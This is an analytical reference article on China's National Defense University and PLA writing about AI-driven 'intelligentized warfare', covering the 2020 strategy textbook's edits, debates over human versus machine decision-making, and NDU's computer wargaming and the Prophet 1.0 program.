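# China's National Defense University and intelligentized warfare

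## The university and the idea of intelligentized warfare

China's National Defense University (NDU), in Beijing's Haidian district, is the highest school of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. NDU trains the officers who go on to the PLA's top commands, and its scholars write about how China should fight. Since the late 2010s, some have written about "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the PLA's term for war in which artificial intelligence and autonomous systems shape sensing, decisions and combat.

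### The university and its sister institutions

Deng Xiaoping, who then chaired the Commission, signed the order that created NDU in December 1985 by merging the PLA's Military Academy, Political Academy and Logistics Academy. In July 2017, under Xi, the Commission made the university much larger by adding the political institutes in Nanjing and Xi'an, the PLA Academy of Art, a later Logistics Academy, the ground forces' command academy in Shijiazhuang, the political academy of the Armed Police and some departments of the Equipment Academy. An author who lists "National Defense University" as an affiliation may therefore teach future theater commanders, or may work in a college that joined only in 2017 and had a different specialty before then.

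NDU's most prominent course of 2026 was political. From April 8 to June 16 it hosted the first training course for senior officers from across the PLA, and Xi called for deeper "political rectification" in the military at the opening, according to China's State Council (2026). In *第一期全军高级干部培训班侧记*, Li and Liu (2026), two reporters for the PLA's newspaper, counted more than 40 lectures on theory and more than ten sessions on key texts over the ten weeks, with Xi's speeches at the center. Hundreds of officers took part, according to Chinese state media reports cited in *What goes on inside the 10-week ideology camp for China's top military* (Zhang, 2026).

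Since 2022 NDU has also brought operational experience into the classroom by having serving commanders, political commissars and senior staff officers, all colonels or above, teach full-time for two years. Blasko (2026) describes the program in *Theory Meets Practice*, drawing on a front-page article in the PLA's newspaper. Presumably someone in the leadership thought the permanent faculty had become too removed from the troops.

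Foreign officers study in a separate part of NDU, the International College of Defense Studies, which teaches them Chinese views of strategy and security. The college serves China's military diplomacy as much as its military education. Foreign graduates usually haven't taken the courses that prepare Chinese officers for high command, so their accounts of NDU's teaching are weak evidence of what the PLA teaches its own generals.

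Three presidents have led the enlarged university. Zheng He took office in June 2017, after leading the Academy of Military Science for half a year. Xu Xueqiang succeeded him in August 2021. Xiao Tianliang, who edited NDU's strategy textbook, followed in February 2023.

It is unclear whether Xiao still holds the post in late 2026. In January David Tsai, a commentator who has several times reported arrests before the Party confirmed them, claimed that Xi had purged Xiao. Tsai made the same claim about Zhong Shaojun, Xi's former aide, who had been NDU's political commissar (the Party's officer alongside the president) until a replacement took over in October 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) relayed both claims and noted that the Party had reported no action against either man.

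The claim about Xiao is plausible given how far the purges have gone. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or rose to that rank afterwards had been purged or possibly purged. The researchers often inferred a possible purge from an officer's absence at meetings. In August 2026 many senior posts still appeared to be held by acting or unconfirmed officers, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). It is safe to say only that Xiao is the last president on the public record.

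NDU has two sister institutions. The Academy of Military Science mainly does research and writes doctrine, though it also teaches. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, trains engineers and develops technology. The Commission also rebuilt this university in 2017, from six schools and a research institute, and took direct control of it, according to the university's website as cited by the journalist Xi Congcong (2026) in *国防科技大学校长调整*. Its president as of June 2026, Lei Yongjun, specializes in the structure of solid-fuel rockets.

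NDU, the Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology are not sharply separated. In July 2017 Yang Xuejun, a computer scientist, moved from the presidency of the National University of Defense Technology to that of the Academy, which put a technologist in charge of doctrine. The Academy and NDU have each published textbooks called *Science of Military Strategy*. People at all three institutions have views on artificial intelligence, and foreign readers easily mistake one officer's view for that of the PLA, or attribute it to NDU when the officer works elsewhere.

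### Machines, networks, algorithms

Chinese military writers describe modernization in three layers. *Mechanization* means machines and platforms, such as the tanks that replaced cavalry. *Informatization* means networks and data, such as a command system that collects data from several radars and passes a target to a missile battery out of sight of them all. *Intelligentization* means AI and autonomy, such as an air-defense system that chooses which incoming missile to shoot at and fires without waiting for an officer. Each layer builds on the earlier ones, so an intelligentized force still needs missiles and a network.

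Chinese writers disagree about whether the third layer is a new kind of war or a better version of the second. The fullest guide to the early debate is *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. It reviews articles in the official newspaper PLA Daily and similar outlets and identifies many of the writers' institutions, so readers can tell NDU writers from the rest.

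Both NDU contributions argue that intelligentized warfare is a break from earlier forms of war. In July 2018, Li Shijiang and two co-authors from NDU's Joint Operations College defined it as a form of war that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. They argued that AI would bring the next military revolution, after gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete and steam brought warships and tanks. Li Minghai, of NDU's National Security College, reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a more Marxist argument that the way people produce goods in an era determines the way they fight. In this scheme, handcraft goes with swords and spears, industry with mechanized war, and the information economy with informatized war. Intelligentized war follows once AI takes over calculation from the human brain.

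Authors elsewhere saw more continuity. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the Army Infantry College, called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Wang Li, who works for the state electronics company CETC, wrote that AI builds on informatization and develops it further. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a position in between. Li argued that because AI is information technology, the new warfare is informatized warfare at a higher level, but that it could still turn out to be as revolutionary as nuclear weapons, depending on how the technology develops. Iida thinks most participants could agree on something like this.

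If AI only improves informatized war, the PLA can keep its organization and doctrine and buy better software, but if AI replaces informatized war, the PLA has to change its command structures, training and perhaps whole branches. Li Minghai's historical scheme does little to settle which is right, because it provides a reason to expect some new form of war once AI dominates production, but no date and no account of what an army should do differently in the meantime.

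### From the Third Offset to Xi's two calls

The United States did much to prompt Chinese interest in the subject. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy. American planners had twice before used technology to offset larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision-guided weapons and stealth. The third strategy was to rely on autonomy, AI and teams of humans and machines, and China was one of the rivals it was meant to counter.

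PLA authors studied the Third Offset closely and took it as a warning. Michael Dahm, a retired US naval intelligence officer, read their articles for *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found that they often cited it as proof that China was behind. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also impressed them, including NDU's wargamer Hu Xiaofeng. But they saw an opportunity in the Third Offset too. Their slogan was "overtaking on the curve", a motor-racing phrase they used to mean that a country that is behind can take the lead when technology changes direction. Dahm found them unanimous in 2020 that China was well behind in military AI, but this was their opinion at the time and isn't evidence of who leads now.

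The idea became policy in October 2017, when Xi, in his report to the Party's 19th Congress, called on the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization and to improve joint operations based on networked information systems. He gave this one sentence in a very long speech and did not define intelligentization. The two NDU articles came out nine and fifteen months later, and Li Shijiang's group and Li Minghai both wrote as though the goal were settled and only the way to reach it needed explaining. That was a natural way to read an order from the chairman of the Commission, though their stated arguments rest on the history of technology.

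Government documents were more cautious. China's 2015 defense white paper built its strategy around "informatized local wars", and the 2019 edition added that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. Dahm thinks the official English version is misleading. In his translation, the Chinese text describes an evolution within informatized warfare, from which intelligentized warfare is now emerging. But the wording he quotes (向信息化战争演变) fits the official translation, "towards" informatized warfare, at least as well. If the official translation is right, the government was telling its officers in 2019 that the shift to informatized warfare was still unfinished, while signs of intelligentized warfare had begun to appear.

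Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Political Bureau, the Party's inner leadership. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Both this call and the one in 2017 include the network, which fits the view that AI builds on informatization. Xi said "speed up" in 2017 and "gradually" in 2026, but this difference in wording is weak evidence of a change in pace. It may be more telling that he set no date for the intelligent military system, though he tied other goals to the PLA's centenary in 2027. In the same speech, he dwelt on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and on corruption in major projects.

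The lecturer at that session, Sun Zheng, came from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, not from NDU. As far as the public can see, the policy consists of a direction and a few phrases. Xi has left it to the military's writers to explain why an intelligentized force should beat one that isn't.

### Why one side wins

PLA theorists use the term "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) for what causes one side to prevail in a given form of war. The mechanisms they propose for intelligentized warfare start from an older idea, *system-of-systems confrontation*. In this view, war is a contest between whole networks of sensors, command posts and weapons, and the side whose network stops working loses, however many weapons it has left.

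Dahm describes the method in two steps. The PLA would first crash the enemy's information networks with missile strikes, jamming or cyberattacks, because a modern force relies on information to hold together. It would then destroy the separated parts of the force with long-range precision fire. In an air-defense force, for example, radars find an aircraft, a command post assigns it to a launcher, and the launcher fires. If the command post loses its links, even undamaged launchers may have no targets. If the first step goes well enough, the PLA would not need to carry out much of the second.

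AI matters here because such networks have grown too large for people to map and attack in real time. An algorithm might find the few nodes whose loss would paralyze the rest, or reroute a military's own network faster than the enemy can cut it. Dahm thinks this emphasis differs from that of American writing, which tends to be about autonomous weapons and what they can hit.

Chinese authors most readily name speed of decision as the mechanism. They like to use an American model, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and place the bottleneck at "decide". Dong Jianmin, whose institution Iida does not give, argued in 2019 that battlefield data change too fast for a human brain to absorb, so a commander who relies on his own brain decides too late for the decision to be useful.

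Li Minghai again made NDU's main contribution here. In PLA Daily in January 2019, he described a move from human decisions to "intelligentized decisions" and expected three kinds. In the first, human-machine decisions, the machine does the heavy computation and the human makes the high-level choices that require some art. In the second, a "cloud brain" would connect scattered units, gather their information and take the central role in command. It could reconfigure itself after a cyberattack and keep working. In the third, "neural network decisions", AI would make strategic choices with no human involved, though this would require further technical advances.

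Swarms work by a different mechanism. Large numbers of cheap unmanned craft can saturate a defense, and because they coordinate among themselves, no single loss cripples the group. This makes them a poor target for an enemy looking for critical nodes. The best-known Chinese treatment is a January 2020 article by Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen, which both Iida and Dahm discuss. The article lists swarm attrition among several future ways of fighting, along with "dormant assault", in which autonomous weapons lie hidden near a target until someone activates them. Neither Iida nor Dahm places Xu, Yang or Hu at NDU, so the article alone does not show that the swarm idea is the university's.

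The idea that better algorithms win has changed most since then. In 2018 Ren and Jing described "intelligence superiority" as an advantage that a force could hold. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a PLA Daily article of November 12, 2026, available on China Military Online, treats the advantage as a matter of how fast a force improves its models. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng argue in it that no edge built before a war will last, because both sides' systems keep learning from combat data. The side that updates its models faster pulls further ahead the longer the fighting goes on. The newspaper printed no affiliations for the three, so this article can't be attributed to NDU either.

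The three authors also want commanders to set the rules of engagement, the limits of authority and the logic of cooperation beforehand, so that many "micro decision centers" can then act on their own within those rules. Dahm had noticed an early form of this idea in 2020, when PLA writers held that control could be built into system design and campaign plans. The approach offers an answer to the familiar Western criticism that a force with such centralized command will stop functioning once its communications fail. It is uncertain whether officers whom the Party has just sent back to school for political rectification would delegate that much to machines or to captains.

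Other institutions promoted similar ideas in 2026. In August, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) described two articles in the journal *China Military Science*. In one, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University wanted algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, a group from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology called for closer human-machine decision-making.

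Writers in this early debate disagreed most sharply over how much decision-making humans should keep. In April 2019, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science answered according to the level of decision. They would give machines command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, where humans react too slowly, except in politically sensitive cases. AI could take over part of campaign planning. However good the technology becomes, they wanted people to keep control of starting and ending wars and of weapons that kill on a large scale. Li Minghai's third kind of decision extends AI into the decisions that Yuan's group reserved for people. He presented this as a forecast that depended on advances that had not yet happened, so it was not a recommendation, let alone NDU's position. Still, among the writers whose institutions are known, Li, who worked at the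 school for China's top commanders, went furthest in envisioning a machine strategist.

Sheng, Liang and Song are closer to Yuan's view. They allow that humans may one day move "outside the loop", but they want people to design the rules and make the final decisions. They also take enemy attacks on the AI itself more seriously than Li did. Poisoned data can corrupt a model, hostile inputs can mislead its sensors, and in a tightly connected system one bad node can bring down the others. Li's cloud brain was supposed to survive a cyberattack by reconfiguring itself, but a network that has learned something false may still be wrong after it reconfigures.

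Part of their remedy is to hand the decision back to a human whenever the system's confidence drops. This is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for speed. Confidence will tend to drop when the enemy is jamming and deceiving, which is how a system-of-systems confrontation begins. Humans would then have to take over when, according to Dong, their slower brains are least able to keep up. If the system were deceived but stayed confident, it would not hand over the decision.

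None of these writers reports an experiment; they argue from history, analogy and what they expect the technology to do. Articles in PLA Daily have the military establishment's tacit endorsement, as Dahm puts it, but they are far from authoritative guidance, and officers use the newspaper to disagree with each other.

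## The Science of Military Strategy and its 2020 edition

NDU uses the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), its strategy textbook, to teach officers on their way to high command, which makes the book more authoritative than an article in PLA Daily. The latest known revision appeared in August 2020, after the first wave of articles on intelligentized warfare. It is a fair guide to which of those ideas NDU's senior faculty considered settled enough to teach.

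### Seven books with one title

The Academy of Military Science published editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* in 1987, 2001 and 2013. NDU published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in May 2017 and again in August 2020. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at US NDU, gives this history in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), which compares the last two versions chapter by chapter. Wuthnow isn't sure the Academy will publish another edition. PLA contacts have suggested that NDU now handles strategy while the Academy concentrates on lower levels of war.

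Xiao Tianliang, then a lieutenant general and NDU's deputy commandant, led the drafting team for the 2015 edition and both revisions. The 2020 team included Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the National Security College (Li Minghai's college), and two professors from the university's strategy research office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team made the chapters fit together. The book is therefore better evidence of an agreed NDU view than anything Li Minghai published under his own name.

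Analysts disagree about how official that view is. *ITOW*, a series of translated Chinese texts from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current strategy. The institute is a US Air Force research center that translated the book into English. Wuthnow more cautiously calls it doctrinal teaching material for commanders at the level of senior colonel and above. The textbook doesn't tell a force how it must operate, as doctrine does, or assign units to targets and dates, as a war plan does. But Wuthnow thinks its writers probably had access to classified documents and based some of their judgments on them. These documents include the *military strategic guidelines*, the Central Military Commission's unpublished statement of China's military strategy.

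NDU may have revised the book again since 2020. The last two gaps between editions were two and three years, and in 2024 the PLA reorganized its space and cyber forces, which have their own chapters in the book. NDU would also have reason to replace a textbook so closely tied to Xiao if Xi has purged him. But foreign scholars don't seem to have a newer text. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, October 2025) still used the 2020 version as the current statement of PLA thinking.

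The way Xiao's team arranged the book reflects his view that a strategist spends much of the time on things other than fighting. The first part presents strategy as a sequence that almost any general staff could follow: judge the situation, decide, plan, carry out the plan and evaluate the results. The second part begins with crisis prevention and deterrence, and reaches war planning only in its fourth chapter. It then covers controlling a war once it has started, and ends with operations other than war and the use of forces overseas. The third part covers the development of each service.

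The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* adds "strategic layout" to the six things that leaders should weigh when they set the guidelines. Strategic layout means dividing limited forces and resources between the main theater, presumably the Taiwan Strait, and everywhere else.

### What the 2020 team changed about AI

The other close reading is *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details* (2022), by Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute. They found more than 1,200 edits between the 2017 and 2020 texts, nearly three per page, so most must be small.

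Many of the edits were probably cuts to save space. The 2020 book has 452 pages, only ten more than its predecessor, but it gained a whole chapter on joint logistics and several new sections. By Wuthnow's page numbers, the sections on wartime political work, strategic reconnaissance and maritime maneuver alone take up about ten pages. Unless the new edition fits more text on each page, the team had to shorten other material to make room for the logistics chapter. A deletion that looks like a change of policy may therefore not reflect one.

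In the postscript, the team writes that it revised the book to "better adapt to the major trend in the form of warfare", which it describes as a shift from informatization to intelligentization. The team also mentions the military reforms and the Commission's new guidelines for the "new era". Wuthnow thinks these guidelines date from some time after the Party Congress of October 2017. Taken alone, the sentence about the trend fits the argument NDU writers made in 2018 and 2019 that AI brings a new form of war.

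Chapter 10, on war planning, is closer to their opponents' view. It has a new section on the characteristics of "informationized local wars" (Wuthnow's rendering of "informatized"), which notes a "rapid development of military intelligentization" and adds that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". This wording implies that AI is changing informatized wars but has not yet replaced them with another kind of war, which is roughly what writers at the Army Infantry College and CETC had maintained. The postscript and the chapter can both be right if the postscript describes where war is going and the chapter describes where it stood in 2020. Even so, the textbook is more conservative than the articles by NDU's own scholars.

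Clay and Lee trace a formula in the edits that makes mechanization the foundation, informatization the lead and intelligentization the direction. For an officer with a budget, this is fairly practical advice to keep buying ships and missiles, organize them around networks, and direct research toward AI. It gives no reason to scrap mechanization or informatization to pay for intelligentization.

Most of the chapters on the services also now include intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. In the navy chapter, the 2017 edition's section on equipment covered mechanized and informatized systems, while the 2020 edition calls for progress in research and development on "intelligentized equipment". The new logistics chapter includes "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities" alongside medical services and transport. These are requirements, so they don't show that the navy or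 the logistics force had any such equipment in 2020.

Clay and Lee found that the team had also made a more suggestive deletion, removing a warning about technology traps hyped by strong powers. Chinese strategists have long worried that a richer rival might talk up a technology to lure others into ruinous spending, and their usual example is the Soviet response to Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program. Readers could easily have applied the old warning to the Third Offset. By 2020 the team may have concluded that military AI was no trap. Or it may have recognized that it could hardly tell officers to be wary of a technology that the chairman of the Commission had ordered them to pursue. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would make the edit a sign of obedience more than of a new technical judgment.

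NDU had begun to teach the subject before Xi gave that order. Wuthnow writes that the 2020 text expands on references to intelligentization in the 2017 revision, which came out that May, five months before the Party Congress.

### Fighting in seven domains

The most important new term in the book is probably *multi-domain integrated joint operations* (多域一体化联合作战). According to Chapter 13, this has become the "basic operational form", the PLA's judgment about the dominant way of fighting it must prepare for. The previous form was "integrated joint operations". This judgment helps underpin the military strategic guidelines, so the new wording may reflect a change in the guidelines, which foreigners can't see.

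The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* describes multi-domain operations as an "advanced stage" of joint operations, with close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain. In an ordinary joint operation, an air force might bomb a port before a navy blockades it. In an invented example of a multi-domain operation, satellites would find a warship, jammers would blind its radar, a cyberattack would delay its orders, and a missile fired from land would hit it, all within minutes. Meanwhile, the crew might be reading on their phones that their government had already asked for a ceasefire. Each action makes the next one easier, and a single command has to time them all. This helps explain why officers who think this way want AI in the command post, even where a textbook passage on joint operations does not call for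 it.

The term "multi-domain integrated joint operations" had less standing elsewhere in the PLA. In November 2020, three months after the textbook appeared, the Commission issued the Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial), which, unlike the textbook, are doctrine. According to *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (2021), from the American research organization CNA, the PLA wants to be able to conduct "integrated joint operations" in multiple domains, which keeps the older name and adds the domains. NIDS (2022), from Iida's institute in Tokyo, lists multi-domain integrated joint operations among the new concepts that the PLA was still researching, together with joint operations "under the conditions of intelligentization". NDU was thus teaching the shift as complete while other observers saw it as still in progress. Textbook writers have a strong incentive to adopt new concepts early, and the guidelines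 may already have changed, but the term alone does not show that any theater command had learned to fight this way.

The *cognitive domain* consists of the perceptions, judgment and will of commanders, troops and publics. Unlike the other six domains, it is not a place where a military can station ships or satellites. The book's most concrete account of how to fight in this domain is in a new section on wartime political work, also in Chapter 10. Political work is the Party's effort to shape what its soldiers think and to keep its organization intact inside the military. Its wartime aims include unifying the thinking of those who fight, controlling military news and "breaking enemy resolve".

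In this section, *The Science of Military Strategy* is concerned with defense, and warns that psychological warfare and the "inciting" of defections grow more intense in informatized and intelligentized wars. It proposes a new model, "political work plus information and network operations", with more active use of WeChat and Weibo. Wuthnow concludes that the Party wants both to keep its grip on information within the PLA and to influence foreigners. Few American or Japanese sailors read Weibo, so the choice of platforms suggests that the first aim matters more here.

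AI plays only a small part in this account. In the passages Wuthnow describes, intelligentized war makes the enemy's persuasion more dangerous, but the writers give algorithms no role in persuading anyone. Mayer goes further and argues that Chinese language models such as DeepSeek suit this kind of work because they could simulate an adversary's decisions or write tailored propaganda to weaken Taiwan's will. That is a reasonable guess about the technology, but Mayer cites no NDU text for it, and the textbook predates these models.

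### Deterrence and the nuclear passages

Chapter 8 covers *strategic deterrence*, which in PLA usage combines nuclear, conventional, space and information means. The Chinese word, 威慑, is also broader than "deterrence", because it can cover pressure to make an opponent do something as well as threats to stop them from acting.

Clay and Lee report two edits that attracted attention. The 2020 team removed language that had set limits on the size of China's nuclear arsenal, and in one passage it dropped the distinction between conventional and nuclear. The removal of the limits looked more significant a year later, when satellite images showed that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. If the drafters knew of the plan, they could not go on teaching that the arsenal would stay small, but they didn't write that it would grow either. The silos are much stronger evidence of the expansion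 than the deletion, which could also reflect a decision to stop discussing numbers in an unclassified book, or ordinary cutting.

The dropped distinction between nuclear and conventional forces is even weaker evidence. A writer may merge the two because the PLA means to use them together, or because the sentence is about something they share, such as the need for secure communications. The change occurs in only one passage, so it is hard to infer a general policy of blurring the line. Such a policy would matter a great deal, because an enemy who can't tell which missiles carry nuclear warheads may hit nuclear ones by accident.

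The team also kept information attack as a means of deterrence, so officers still learn that threatening to paralyze an enemy's networks can prevent or limit a war. This is system-of-systems confrontation used as a threat. But a state that demonstrates a cyber weapon to make the threat believable also shows the enemy which vulnerability to patch.

Another addition may be relevant to nuclear forces. Chapter 11, on war operations, now opens with "strategic reconnaissance and strategic early warning", which the 2020 edition calls a "cornerstone of national security". A country with good early warning can launch its missiles before incoming ones destroy them. Wuthnow does not make this connection and says the section is about collecting and distributing intelligence for strategic decisions, which could be just as useful in a conventional war.

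### A decisive turn?

Mayer, a doctoral student who works on security and military innovation, sees the 2020 book as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict. Wuthnow, by contrast, calls it "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy". The wording of Chapter 10 favors Wuthnow, because the drafters devoted the new section to informatized local wars with some intelligentized features rather than to a new kind of war.

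The edits also suggest that the team behind the 2020 edition did not think AI had overturned strategy. According to Wuthnow, the most extensive changes in the third part, apart from the new logistics chapter, concern the People's Armed Police, which had just been reformed. Much of the other new material is about Party control in wartime and operations in distant seas. The table of contents lists no chapter on AI, which the team would probably have added if it had seen AI as such a fundamental change.

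The best support for Mayer's view comes from two parts of the textbook that Wuthnow describes and Mayer doesn't mention. The postscript describes a shift toward intelligentization, and the term now appears in most of the service chapters. Both support a claim about the direction of PLA thinking. For the stronger claims, Mayer cites the textbook without page numbers or turns to other writers. Mayer relies on an article by the American scholar Taylor Fravel to argue that the PLA sees AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them, and on a 2024 Chinese article to say that China treats artificial general intelligence as an extension of intelligentization. Neither article can show what Xiao's team "codified" in 2020. The word "doctrinal" also overstates the authority of a teaching text.

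Some of Mayer's questions are still good, but the textbook doesn't answer them. One is whether a Party that insists on absolute leadership will accept advice from a machine it hasn't vetted politically.

### The campaign textbook and the translations

Officers also have to learn the level below strategy, which covers campaigns such as a blockade or an island landing. NDU's standard text on campaigns is the *Science of Campaigns* (战役学), which teaches joint operations under informatized conditions. It was last revised in 2006, ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and also before Xi's reforms replaced the PLA's military regions with theater commands and created the Joint Logistic Support Force. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* therefore describes war as acquiring intelligentized features, while the *Science of Campaigns* does not cover how to run a campaign that has them.

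Wuthnow noticed this gap and suggested that the new joint operations guidelines might prompt NDU to revise the older text. If the Academy of Military Science has taken over responsibility for the lower levels of war, as PLA contacts told him, NDU may never produce that revision. Commanders may also learn newer campaign methods from classified manuals. In the open literature, NDU's ideas about AI are most developed at the strategic level, where they are also most abstract.

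The newest book has the weakest English translation, a further problem for readers who don't know Chinese. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In their Own Words* credits teams from several organizations and a translation effort called Project Everest for the campaign text. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* credits the same groups for the Academy's edition. The institute translated the 2020 textbook with its own automated engine, but warns readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors". Mayer labels the text "Author's translation" in the reference list but links to the institute's file.

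A machine translation is good enough to show that a topic is in the book, which chapter and Chinese page to check, and roughly what the writers think of it. It isn't reliable enough to support an argument that depends on one word. Dahm disputed a preposition even in the official English version of China's 2019 white paper. An engine may also translate one Chinese term in two ways, so that the reader sees two concepts, or translate two terms with the same English word and hide a difference. A search for a phrase that finds nothing proves little, since the translation may use another phrase. Readers can't find the nuclear edits from a translation of the 2020 edition alone, because the deleted sentences aren't in it. They need the 2017 Chinese text as well.

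## Hu Xiaofeng's wargames and the AI commander

Hu Xiaofeng, a systems engineer and major general, built the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. For years he was responsible for setting the values that NDU's wargames required and a textbook could leave out, such as each radar's range and how often each missile hits. NDU has done most of its work on AI in command within wargames of this kind.

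### Ten million lines of code

The PLA had computer wargames before Hu arrived. Staff schools and military regions ran their own wargaming centers, and programmers and officers coordinated badly. Leaders didn't trust the software and units didn't want to use it, according to a PLA assessment that Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation cites in War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming* (2015). Many earlier games also followed a script, or ended the way the umpires thought they should.

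In 1997 the Central Military Commission reportedly ordered Hu's transfer from the National University of Defense Technology to NDU to fix this. Hu had been one of the first students in the systems engineering department of Qian Xuesen, whom China honors as the father of its space program. At first Hu struggled to find enough programmers. In 1999 the PLA merged its scattered wargaming laboratories into one organization centered on NDU and made Hu its chief designer. His team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Cheng pieced this history together from Chinese news reports, which rarely cover generals' failures in detail.

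The first product, "Whetstone", appeared in the early 2000s and let the staff of a whole theater fight a campaign over a military network. Hu followed it with "Absolute Victory", the PLA's first computer game at the strategic level, which added politics and economics to the fighting. In 2007 Hu apparently began work on a system to link the campaign and strategic levels.

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its officers worry about "peace disease", meaning that the army has gone soft and forgotten what combat is like. They can't follow the old PLA maxim of learning war by fighting it. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, argues in China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) that wargames partly fill this gap. A commander can make a terrible decision, see the consequences, and try again. The games also train officers to decide quickly with incomplete information,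 which a scripted exercise can't do.

### How the game works

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian body, explain in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that a typical computer wargame has units, a map, a scenario and rules. A red side plays a blue side, and each sees only what its own units can see. In the PLA's exercises, the "blue force" plays the enemy.

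Adjudication means working out what happens when units fight. When a tank fires at an infantry squad, for example, the program rates the attack, adjusts the rating for the circumstances, looks up a basic result and then adjusts that result. Dice rolls affect the last two steps, so the same shot may destroy the squad or do nothing. Players cannot replace the units they lose, whereas in many video games they can build more.

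Hu's system could show players the algorithms behind a result. If a general lost half a division, the staff could look up why, and the general couldn't blame a biased umpire. The algorithms may still be wrong, however, because they depend on figures such as how often missiles hit and when troops break. Ideally, these figures come from combat, but the PLA has to take them from test ranges, exercises and other countries' wars.

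The opponent is harder to represent, because officers who play the blue force have usually attended the same schools as the officers they are fighting and may well make an American admiral act like a PLA officer. This is one reason Hu became interested in an AI blue force.

Hu views war as a complex system whose outcome depends on how its many parts react to each other. Adding up each side's tanks and missiles can't predict the result, because commanders keep changing what they do. In a 2017 survey that Yin and colleagues summarize, Hu and several co-authors wrote that the difficulty of wargaming lies in simulating intelligent human behavior. They reduced the problem to understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next. They added that each level of command needs a different kind of understanding, so a program that analyzes a skirmish well may be useless to a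 theater commander.

If Hu is right, a wargame can't forecast who would win a war over Taiwan, but playing against a clever opponent can show a staff which of its assumptions such an enemy would exploit.

### AlphaGo's lesson

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, seemed to offer such an opponent. It used one kind of neural network to judge positions on the Go board and another to choose moves. It learned from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. Its defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016 suggested that a machine might work out how a good strategist thinks through practice, without anyone having to write it down.

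The PLA held high-level seminars on the match. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) points out that the PLA was learning from a board game, when it usually learned from other countries' wars. Its strategists concluded that AI could handle the kind of complex analysis that command requires and might produce stratagems no human would think of. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for humans to follow. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Commission's science and technology arm, predicted a profound military revolution.

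Go is a poor model of war in several ways, though. Both players see the whole board, they start with equal forces, and chance plays no part. A Go player makes about 150 decisions in a game, while a wargame can require thousands.

The imbalance between the sides may matter most for a program that learns as AlphaGo did, by playing copies of itself. This method works well when the sides are about equal, but in some of the scenarios that Yin and colleagues describe, red has better reconnaissance while blue has more tanks and is stronger overall. The copy that plays red may then lose so often that it learns little. Dice also make learning harder, because some bad moves succeed and some good ones fail. Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the newest version of a program may lose to an opponent that an older version could beat.

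### Prophet 1.0 and military-civil fusion

In September 2017, two months after the merger that enlarged NDU, its Joint Operations College hosted a national forum on AI and wargaming. Prophet 1.0, a program from the Institute of Automation, played human teams there unaided and won seven games to one. An evenly matched program would win at least seven of eight games only about one time in 28, so Prophet was probably better than those teams at that game. It beat leading teams again in December, three to one.

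It is less clear what sort of intelligence Prophet had. According to Yin and colleagues, most Chinese wargame programs of the period ran on rules that programmers had drawn from expert human players. Such a program can win without having discovered anything about strategy, because it never gets tired or forgets a unit. The organizers also started with fairly simple land battles and planned to move on to naval, air and cyber warfare.

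*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (Chang Chih-wei 張志威, 2026) is more alarming. Chang, a retired Taiwanese army colonel writing in Taiwan's naval journal, credits Prophet with working out where hidden units are and what they intend, and warns that Taiwan's ships could no longer count on concealment. That claim goes well beyond what a contest between game players shows. A program can learn where people tend to hide on a familiar map without being able to find a real ship whose captain is trying to deceive it.

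Prophet is a good example of *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of using civilian science and industry to serve the armed forces and military research to benefit the economy. A civilian institute wrote the program, and a military college hosted the match. Two months earlier, the State Council's national AI plan had called for AI to support command decisions and military simulation.

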